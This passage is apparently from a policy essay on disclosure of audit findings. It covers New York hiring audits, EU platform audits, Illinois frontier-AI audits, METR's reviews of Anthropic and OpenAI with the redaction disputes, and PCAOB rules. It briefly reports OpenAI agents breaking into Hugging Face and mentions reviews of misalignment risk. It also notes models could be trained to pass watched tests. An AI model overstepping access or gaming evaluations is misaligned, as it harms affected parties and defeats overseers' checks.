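Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to publish the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the report. The platform may first remove confidential information and anything that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete version to the European Commission and the regulator in its home country, with reasons for the cuts. In its guidance, the Commission reminds platforms that the Act aims for broad transparency and public scrutiny. Still,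 the platform decides what to cut, and readers have to trust the authorities to object if it cuts too much.

These reports are far longer than New York's tables. BDO (2025) produced an 86-page audit of X, with appendices that include its contract with the company. But the appendix on test procedures and sampling is only one page long, too short to include the samples themselves, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the tests would need the auditor's working papers.

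Anyone can find missing reports under the Act by comparing the Commission's list of platforms with the published reports, so the Act has no equivalent of null compliance. Gjorgjiev (2026) identified two listed platforms, Temu and XNXX.com, that had no report when the second round came out in late 2025. In New York, Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers had failed to publish a required audit.

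### What the platform audits found

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the second round, 19 of the 23 platforms in scope received one.

The opinions on individual duties were much more favorable. According to KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that itself audits platforms under the Act, 72% of opinions in the first round were positive and 11% were negative. In the second, 79% were positive and 6% negative. A platform can evidently fail overall because of a few faults, so without the breakdown by duty, readers could hardly tell a careful platform from a careless one. The figures from Gjorgjiev and KPMG cover the first two rounds, and a third was due around the end of November 2026.

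The fall in negative opinions may mean that platforms fixed their faults. It could also partly reflect the audit benchmarks, some of which platforms define themselves, as *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The paper, from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, also criticises gaps in the audits and finds that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully examine systemic risks, especially those from recommendation systems.

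Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require a platform to assess the systemic risks its service creates and then reduce them. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure and whether its paperwork met the Act's formal requirements. In the first round of audits, most opinions under these two articles were positive, with or without comments, and only X received any negative ones. A positive opinion based on these checks shows that a platform has assessed its recommendation system, but not that the system is safe.

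The reports are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how the reports for eight platforms popular with influencers covered a simple duty, letting users mark their posts as advertising. The auditors documented compliance in significantly different ways, so when one report has more detail, readers can't tell whether the platform did more to comply or the auditor described its work more fully.

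Despite these faults, the audits can improve on unverified self-reporting, and outsiders have found them useful. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* judged them more useful on average than platforms' own risk assessments. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first audits of 19 platforms and search engines as a possible answer to the long-standing complaint that nobody verifies the figures platforms publish about their own conduct.

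### Did a published finding lead to a penalty?

X received the only negative audit opinions on systemic risk, and the Commission later fined it. The audit can't have started the case, though, because the Commission opened it in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out. The fine also concerned duties other than systemic risk, including researchers' access to public data. The audit may still have added to what the Commission knew.

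The Commission's investigations also influenced the audits. In the first round, for companies that the Commission was already investigating, auditors issued four disclaimers on systemic risk, meaning that they declined to give an opinion. A private firm would understandably not want to pre-empt the regulator, but as a result the public learned least about some of the platforms that the authorities most suspected.

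New York's enforcement record is even more limited. The Comptroller's re-check is the clearest case of a published audit leading to official action, and that action was criticism of the city.

### The two laws compared

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The platform, which also pays |
| What the auditor measures | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with each of the platform's duties |
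| What is public | A summary, if the employer thinks the law applies | The report, minus the platform's cuts, and the platform's response |
| Who sees the rest | Nobody outside automatically | The Commission and the home country's regulator get the complete report, and the Commission can question the auditor |
| Who can act on it | The city's consumer and worker department can penalise a missing audit or notice, but a bad ratio is a matter for other agencies or the courts | The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act |

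The European law is stronger on most of these points, but New York's has the advantage of requiring auditors to report a number that describes what happened to people, which anyone can compare with 0.8. Under the European law, an auditor can check a platform's compliance with dozens of duties without measuring how often the platform showed a child something dangerous.

### What more detail would fix

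New York City could fix several faults in its law by requiring employers to publish ratios for each job, report how many applicants in the audit were their own, and calculate the ratios at the cut-off they actually use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for applicants of unknown race or sex and showing how much the missing information could change each ratio. These are small additions to a table, and none would expose an applicant or a trade secret as long as the groups are reasonably large.

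In Europe, researchers could check an auditor's judgement if they had the test results and samples. A common format would make the reports easier to compare without making them longer.

Requiring more detail would not make the employers that publish no audit start doing so, and it might increase their number. A fuller report gives a rejected applicant's lawyer more to work with, while the penalty for not publishing stays the same. New York would do better to first settle which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest that it should apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. With both changes, the city would have a list to check, and an employer that used a tool without a registered audit would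 clearly be breaking the law.

Publishing an audit cannot reveal evidence that the auditor never gathered. If the auditor only confirmed that a platform has a risk assessment, the working papers will contain the assessment and a note that it exists. Lawmakers who want to know whether a recommendation system harms people have to require a test of the system, and then decide who may read the results.

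## Who sees the findings when a frontier AI developer is audited?

Illinois lawmakers decided that when one of the largest AI developers is audited, state officials will get the same redacted report as everyone else. Those audits don't start until 2028. For now, most of what outsiders know about what happens inside these companies comes from reviews that the companies agreed to, on terms they helped set. In one of the latest, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. On 4 December 2026, it declined to show that evidence to a committee of British MPs.

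### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026, Capitol News Illinois reports. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of disaster, such as a biological weapons attack, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither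 may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor has a right to all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions, but the company may require the auditor to read it on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers. A researcher who later wanted to check the audit might find that the evidence had stayed with the company.

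The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

This is a governance audit, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore receive a favourable report, much as Google did when an assessor measured its privacy practices against Google's own goals.

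Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

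For each redaction, the company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret. It must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

| Reader | What the Illinois law provides |
|---|---|
| The auditor | All material reasonably necessary for the audit, under the company's security rules |
| The company | The full report |
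| The attorney general and the state agency | The redacted report |
| Researchers, journalists and everyone else | The redacted report and a high-level summary |

As the third row shows, the two offices can ask the company for access to the report, but the Act specifies that they receive it "with redactions". DLA Piper (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), both from law firms that advise companies on the Act, also describe a redacted copy going to the state.

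### Who could challenge a redaction in Illinois?

If a company blacks out an embarrassing finding and calls it a trade secret, it breaks the Act, but few people outside the company could tell. The auditor would know, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text whose audit provisions match the enacted ones, lets only the attorney general sue. The penalty for failing to publish a compliant document is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An attorney general who suspected excessive redaction would have to start from the redacted copy. In a lawsuit, the state could presumably demand the original, which is one reason to require the company to keep it. Safety staff could also tip off the attorney general, since the bill protects them when they report a violation to that office.

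Journalists can't use a records request to see the redacted material. If the two offices hold an unredacted audit report or any of the auditor's notes and working papers, the Act exempts those documents from the state's freedom of information law. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain such documents sometimes, but the audit provisions give officials no right to them.

The same officials already receive other confidential material. Each large developer must send the state agency a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts those summaries from records requests too. If the agency can keep the summaries secret, it could probably do the same with a full audit report. The exemptions would then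 make sense, because the state could examine the evidence without having to give it to anyone who asked.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the public gets the redacted audit and officials get the complete one. Illinois copied the provision for public release but not the one that gives officials the complete audit.

### What the other frontier rules add

Few other rules for frontier developers specify who can read an audit, mainly because few require one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Capitol News Illinois describes it as requiring one independent audit, when a developer first becomes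 large enough to be covered, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives officials a larger role. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, along with any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations. The public may get only a summary.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract before anyone has decided who will read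 the findings.

### METR's early reviews

The most informative examples of outside review involve METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and investigates their risks. METR usually states in its published reviews what control the company under review had over the text, so readers can follow how the terms have changed.

In an October 2025 post, METR (2025) described its review of how OpenAI had tested an open model for dangerous capabilities before release. The review produced 17 recommendations. METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to send the post to OpenAI for review and approval, so OpenAI could have blocked a description it disliked. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post.

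Company control did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Most readers of the risk report could have made this criticism only if Anthropic had published the survey's details.

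METR's next major review covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. All the earlier published accounts had come from the companies involved, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

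Critics objected to the investigation's scope as well as the redaction right. OpenAI had limited it to one week of the agents' activity and a fixed list of questions, so the investigators could not tell whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. However, OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the data proved insufficient.

The critics also argued that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Money is probably not METR's main problem, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donors can't give it access to a company's unreleased models or internal messages. Unlike an inspector general, METR can't subpoena a company that refuses access, so it can only publicise the refusal or walk away.

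### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks, so the public learned about the terms from a leak.

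The companies were most worried about embedded assessments. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could take those methods to a competitor without copying any documents. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. The second precaution would make it harder to compare companies, and few people are qualified to do this work. A third person described a more basic difficulty to Reuters: the information a company most wants to keep secret can also show how risky its model is.

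According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), until at least 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe all of its work, since evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

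The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others had probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. But both attacks came from outside, so a ban on working for two companies would not have prevented them.

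On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see that information and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

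Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks but kept the power to require redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Others cannot repeat a test if the company redacts the data behind it.

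Five days later METR published a review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. However, the reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had few other secrets to reveal. The November assessment was a harder test because METR had seen much more.

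| METR's work | Published | The company's control over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's tests on an open model | October 2025 | Review and approval | METR published an account of its recommendations |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR published the first outside account |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | October 2026 | Veto, and redaction of any part | No redactions |
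| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

### What Anthropic removed in November

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than companies and governments can respond. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

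METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

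Readers can see part of the evidence. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR estimated that the score had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of treating the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Possible reasons for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its competitors tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

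An expert would want the rest of the evidence to choose between such readings. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it meant the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

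Under an approach to transparency that METR published on 14 October, it could tell readers whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The Illinois rule on describing redactions has the same limitation.

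Much of the missing evidence was also ambiguous, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the rate had roughly doubled, but outsiders can't find out why anyone on the team saw it differently.

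### The two versions of the risk report

A companion review shows why someone outside the company needs to see the detail. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR a private version. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under two times, which it described as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

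From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public statement, "not yet by a factor of two", was therefore accurate on this measure. But METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, since they could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR still published both the disagreement and the comparison between the two versions.

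To Anthropic's credit, it let METR examine a sensitive subject and publish a less reassuring conclusion than its own, whereas HireVue narrowed its audit. Without METR's assessment, the public would know only what was in the August report.

### The request from Parliament

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has been looking at developments in AI. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report and the basis for the redactions.

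Anthropic declined on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. The company would not provide the unredacted report or the missing passages because, according to the reply, the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

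Byrne (2026) answered the same day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks facing the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

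### Is the refusal justified?

Anthropic has a public-interest reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one. If the missing passages explain how the company has sped up its research, a leak could help every competitor do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. That would worsen the problem that worries the committee, and a company that believes AI development is moving too fast has reason to prevent it.

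The objection to giving this material to MPs is also reasonable. A committee has many members and staff, and most of them have no training in handling commercially sensitive information. Anthropic also could not be sure that the document would stay confidential. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published many of them because it thought the public should see them.

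White's letter gives reasons to keep the information from the public, and therefore from competitors, but no reason to keep it from a small number of people bound to secrecy. METR's staff have already read it, and Anthropic says it trusts them with access similar to its employees'. The company could argue that MPs are less careful than METR, but it would then need to suggest another official reader. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate, since it employs technical specialists and, according to White's letter, already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

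What Anthropic wants from lawmakers strengthens the committee's case. The same letter points to a new essay by Amodei that proposes principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI helps build better AI. To set such a limit sensibly, Parliament would need to know how fast the process is now, how it is measured and how reliable the measurements are, and the redacted evidence bears on all three.

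Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay that appeared six weeks before the November report. Cotra warns against treating outside evaluators as if they could simply verify or audit a claim that a model is safe. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that other accountants know and can dispute, but the study of whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods. Companies also seldom make claims precise enough to be proved false. If the evidence stays secret, other experts can't improve the methods, and standards will develop slowly.

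This argument supports wide publication rather than only a confidential copy for MPs. A committee that reads the full report in private can hold Anthropic to account, but it can't tell other scientists what was wrong with the analysis. Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is also strongest against wide publication, so both sides' best arguments concern the same evidence, which is the most useful to researchers and rivals. How much of that evidence selected experts could see depends on the terms of access.

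The refusal is hardest to justify where the missing material would help readers judge how solid METR's conclusion is without helping a competitor. Examples might include a staff survey's sample size or the spread between several estimates, though only people who have read the redacted passages know whether they contain such details. Anthropic currently decides which passages are too dangerous to share. METR can report that it disagrees, but neither METR nor Byrne's committee can overrule the company. A Commons committee can formally call for documents, but it has little practical power over records that a company keeps in another country.

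## How can detailed findings be shared with some readers and not others?

Anthropic and Byrne's committee were arguing over a report that already existed, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Tiered access gives different readers different levels of detail under different conditions, on terms that the parties or a lawmaker set before the audit starts. The terms must specify who reads which version, who may cut passages, who rules on disputed cuts and when the cut passages will be released.

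### How much should an evaluator publish?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for what the public learns from a review inside a frontier developer. It assumes the developer's staff receive the full findings in every case.

| What the public gets | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers risk least, so they may be readier to host a review | Outsiders don't know a review took place and can't press for repairs |
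| A statement of who was reviewed, why and when | No review is completely hidden | Readers may take the review itself as proof of good practice |
| A summary of the scope, main findings, limits and recommendations | The public learns the findings, and there is less text to check for secrets | Outsiders can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report that adds methods, evidence and open questions | Experts can find gaps, and other developers can learn from the faults | It takes more work and exposes more, so developers may refuse to take part |

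The two sides may also disagree about what to include in the summary. The developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it revealed an important weakness.

Developers might accept more openness if the contract had an exit clause letting them block the findings, as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. A developer that used the clause would at least attract suspicion, because readers would know it had blocked a report they were expecting. If the contract had promised only a statement, readers could infer nothing from the lack of findings.

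The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, because models and safeguards change too fast for an annual report to stay accurate. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

The developer would also have a narrow right to redact. The paper cites limits proposed by Dario Amodei, which would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. This is narrower than OpenAI's right to cut any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. But "commercially sensitive" could still cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's report on how fast its research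 is accelerating, since Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for the redactions. A narrower rule would require the company to explain how a competitor could use the passage, and why the evaluator couldn't solve the problem by rounding a figure or leaving out a name.

An evaluator's statement about redactions helps readers decide how far to trust a conclusion, but it can't replace the missing evidence. Evaluators can also easily neglect to provide one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the text. The published version still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

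### Versions for boards, officials and the public

Brundage and colleagues propose a lightly redacted version, between the full report and the public summary, for the developer's other employees and relevant government bodies. They also want the auditor to attest that the public summary is fair.

The attestation would be useful in the hiring example because an auditor who had found a ratio of 0.63 for office jobs would have to decide whether to sign a summary that gave only 0.86. An auditor who wanted the employer's business next year might still sign, so somebody else needs to be able to compare the two documents.

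*Outsider Oversight* proposes an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set standards, monitor auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. It might also vet the people who apply for access to a company's system. Auditors could have indirect access, as when the US standards institute tests face recognition software through an interface that protects the companies' models. Journalists, law firms and campaign groups could qualify as auditors, and an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor could lose their credentials.

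The same paper calls for every audit result to be entered in a register, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. With a register, the company would no longer decide who could read it. The register would work best if auditors filed the results themselves, because clients could not then withhold audits, as they did in New York when they paid for audits and declined to post them.

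Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The AI body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Until it existed, disagreements over redactions would go to arbitration.

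### Courts, secure rooms and software deadlines

American courts use protective orders to let people work with secrets without publishing them. Many orders let some of the opposing company's employees read ordinary confidential papers but reserve the most sensitive ones for its outside lawyers and approved experts. An expert reviewing source code may have to use a computer with no internet connection and print only short extracts. Anyone who breaks the order can be penalized for contempt of court.

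These orders also handle disputes well. Under the model order used by the federal court in northern California, a company labels its own documents confidential, but it may not do so indiscriminately. If the other side objects, the company has to justify the label to the judge. METR had no judge to go to when Anthropic cut its report. But the process depends on somebody objecting, and two companies in a lawsuit may both prefer secrecy, which leaves nobody in the case to represent the public.

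Statistical agencies have more experience with personal records. At the US Census Bureau's research data centres, approved researchers swear to protect the data, work in a secure facility and take away only results that officials have checked. A researcher who reveals confidential data can go to prison for up to five years. The officials check whether a table could identify a person or a business, not whether it would embarrass anyone. An audit scheme should likewise leave the analysis to researchers and limit officials to checking for confidential information.

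Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members read the other side's confidential data in an isolated "clean room" and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors. They also want secure environments that stop the developer from watching the tests, since it could otherwise train its model to pass them. Software that protects both sides exists, but by January 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems not in live use.

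None of these arrangements includes a rule for when secrecy should end. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and sets a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day limit. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within a week of its private report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire.

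An auditor could make the same kind of announcement, which would warn customers without helping attackers much. But Project Zero can set deadlines because it owns its findings and needs nobody's permission to publish. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't publish on a deadline unless the contract or the law sets one.

### The 12-month rule for accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest accounting firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Under the US Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* (2019), it reports its findings to state regulators and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and publishes a version with confidential information removed. If a firm corrects the problems the PCAOB finds in its quality controls (its systems for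 making sure its audits are sound) within 12 months, the PCAOB must keep those criticisms out of the public version.

While the rule keeps other findings private for a time, the PCAOB publishes serious faults in individual audits from the start. But it decided early on not to name the companies whose accounts the audit firm had audited badly, as its *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* explains.

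PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes what happens to the hidden criticisms:

1. The firm has 12 months to show the inspection staff what it has done.
2. The staff assess whether the firm has made a real change that addresses the criticism, is well designed, is in operation and works, or can be expected to.
3. The board decides whether it is satisfied. A firm can pass without finishing the job if it has made enough progress on a repair that takes longer.
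4. If the board isn't satisfied, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

Promises alone don't usually satisfy PCAOB staff. Their discussion paper *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, which the board has not endorsed, covers 34 firms. Successful firms typically combined new compulsory tools with training and monitoring, while unsuccessful ones repeated old measures or claimed to comply without offering evidence. In one case, only two of the seven partners who needed a training course had attended it.

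The threat of publication is sometimes carried out, but it doesn't always work. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte, Grant Thornton and nine other firms. This was the fourth year in a row that it had criticised Deloitte's and Grant Thornton's quality controls.

The scheme also depends on a regulator whose work outsiders can't see. In its 2022 and 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on whether the firms improved so quickly. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks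 apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. One possible explanation is that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the drafts.

The post describes this as speculation, and the firms may really have improved. But the law keeps drafts, objections and reviews confidential, so the public can't find out which explanation is right. The firms may tell their clients' audit committees, and Congress could probably demand the documents. A regulator that rules on secret findings should at least publish how many it removed or softened after an objection. The PCAOB's rules may change soon, since it gave an outside advisory group several topics in summer 2026, including inspection reporting and remediation (PCAOB, 2026).

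Another limitation of the rule for algorithmic audits is that a criticism stays secret permanently if the firm corrects the problem in time. That secrecy is acceptable when the criticism concerns a weak internal procedure, because the aim is to get the procedure repaired. But the rule is a bad one for a finding that a tool has already treated people unfairly, because correcting the tool doesn't compensate them.

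### A scheme for the hiring audit

Suppose the invented employer is a public agency with an inspector general, and a law requires the audit. The scheme could look like this:

| Reader | What they receive | When | Their duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary with the ratio for each kind of job, the counts behind it and a note on the 100 missing women; the redacted report; a list of the cuts and the reasons for them | 30 days after the auditor finishes | None |
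| Journalists | The same documents, and a chance to question the auditor | A week before the public | Hold the story until the publication date |
| Vetted researchers | The full report, the auditor's tests, the tool's original decisions and the applicant records without names, all in a secure room | From publication, once a regulator has approved the project | Protect personal data and trade secrets, and publish the results |
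| The inspector general | Everything, including names, drafts and the uncut report | As soon as the auditor finishes | Keep lawful secrets, rule on disputed cuts and report serious faults |

The public would see the 0.63 ratio for office jobs and that, because of the missing women, it could be anywhere between 0.53 and 0.81. Journalists would get a week's head start to give them time to find a statistician. Anyone else who accepted the embargo could have the same head start, so nobody would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

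Researchers could test whether the bookkeeping certificate explains the gap. If it doesn't, they could publish the selection rates for men and women who hold the certificate, without revealing anything about an individual applicant. The official who checks their results would look only for personal data and trade secrets.

The agency would propose its cuts within ten days and give a reason for each. The auditor would say whether each cut affected the conclusions, and the inspector general would rule before the publication date. Inspectors general don't have this power today, so the law would have to create it. If the ruling came late, the auditor would publish the passages the agency had called commercially sensitive but withhold personal data, because the applicants have no part in the dispute and could not undo the exposure.

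The auditor would publish some details later. Suppose the auditor also finds that applicants can raise their scores by pasting the job advertisement into their CVs in white text. The first report would say that applicants can manipulate the scores, but not how. The agency would then have 90 days to repair the tool before the auditor published the method. If the agency missed the deadline, automatic publication would be harder to defend than it is in software, because users can stop running a faulty program but honest applicants can't protect themselves from cheats. The inspector general should therefore be able to extend the secrecy once, with a public notice that the fault remains.

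The 12-month rule would suit criticism of the agency's internal procedures, such as its failure to train the staff who keep applicant files. It would not apply to the 0.63 figure, because the women the agency rejected this year would still need that figure to decide whether to bring a claim, even if the agency corrected the tool next spring.

A private employer has no inspector general, so a regulator would have to fill that role. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could do it if the city gave it the power to demand full reports.

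### What would leaks and administration cost?

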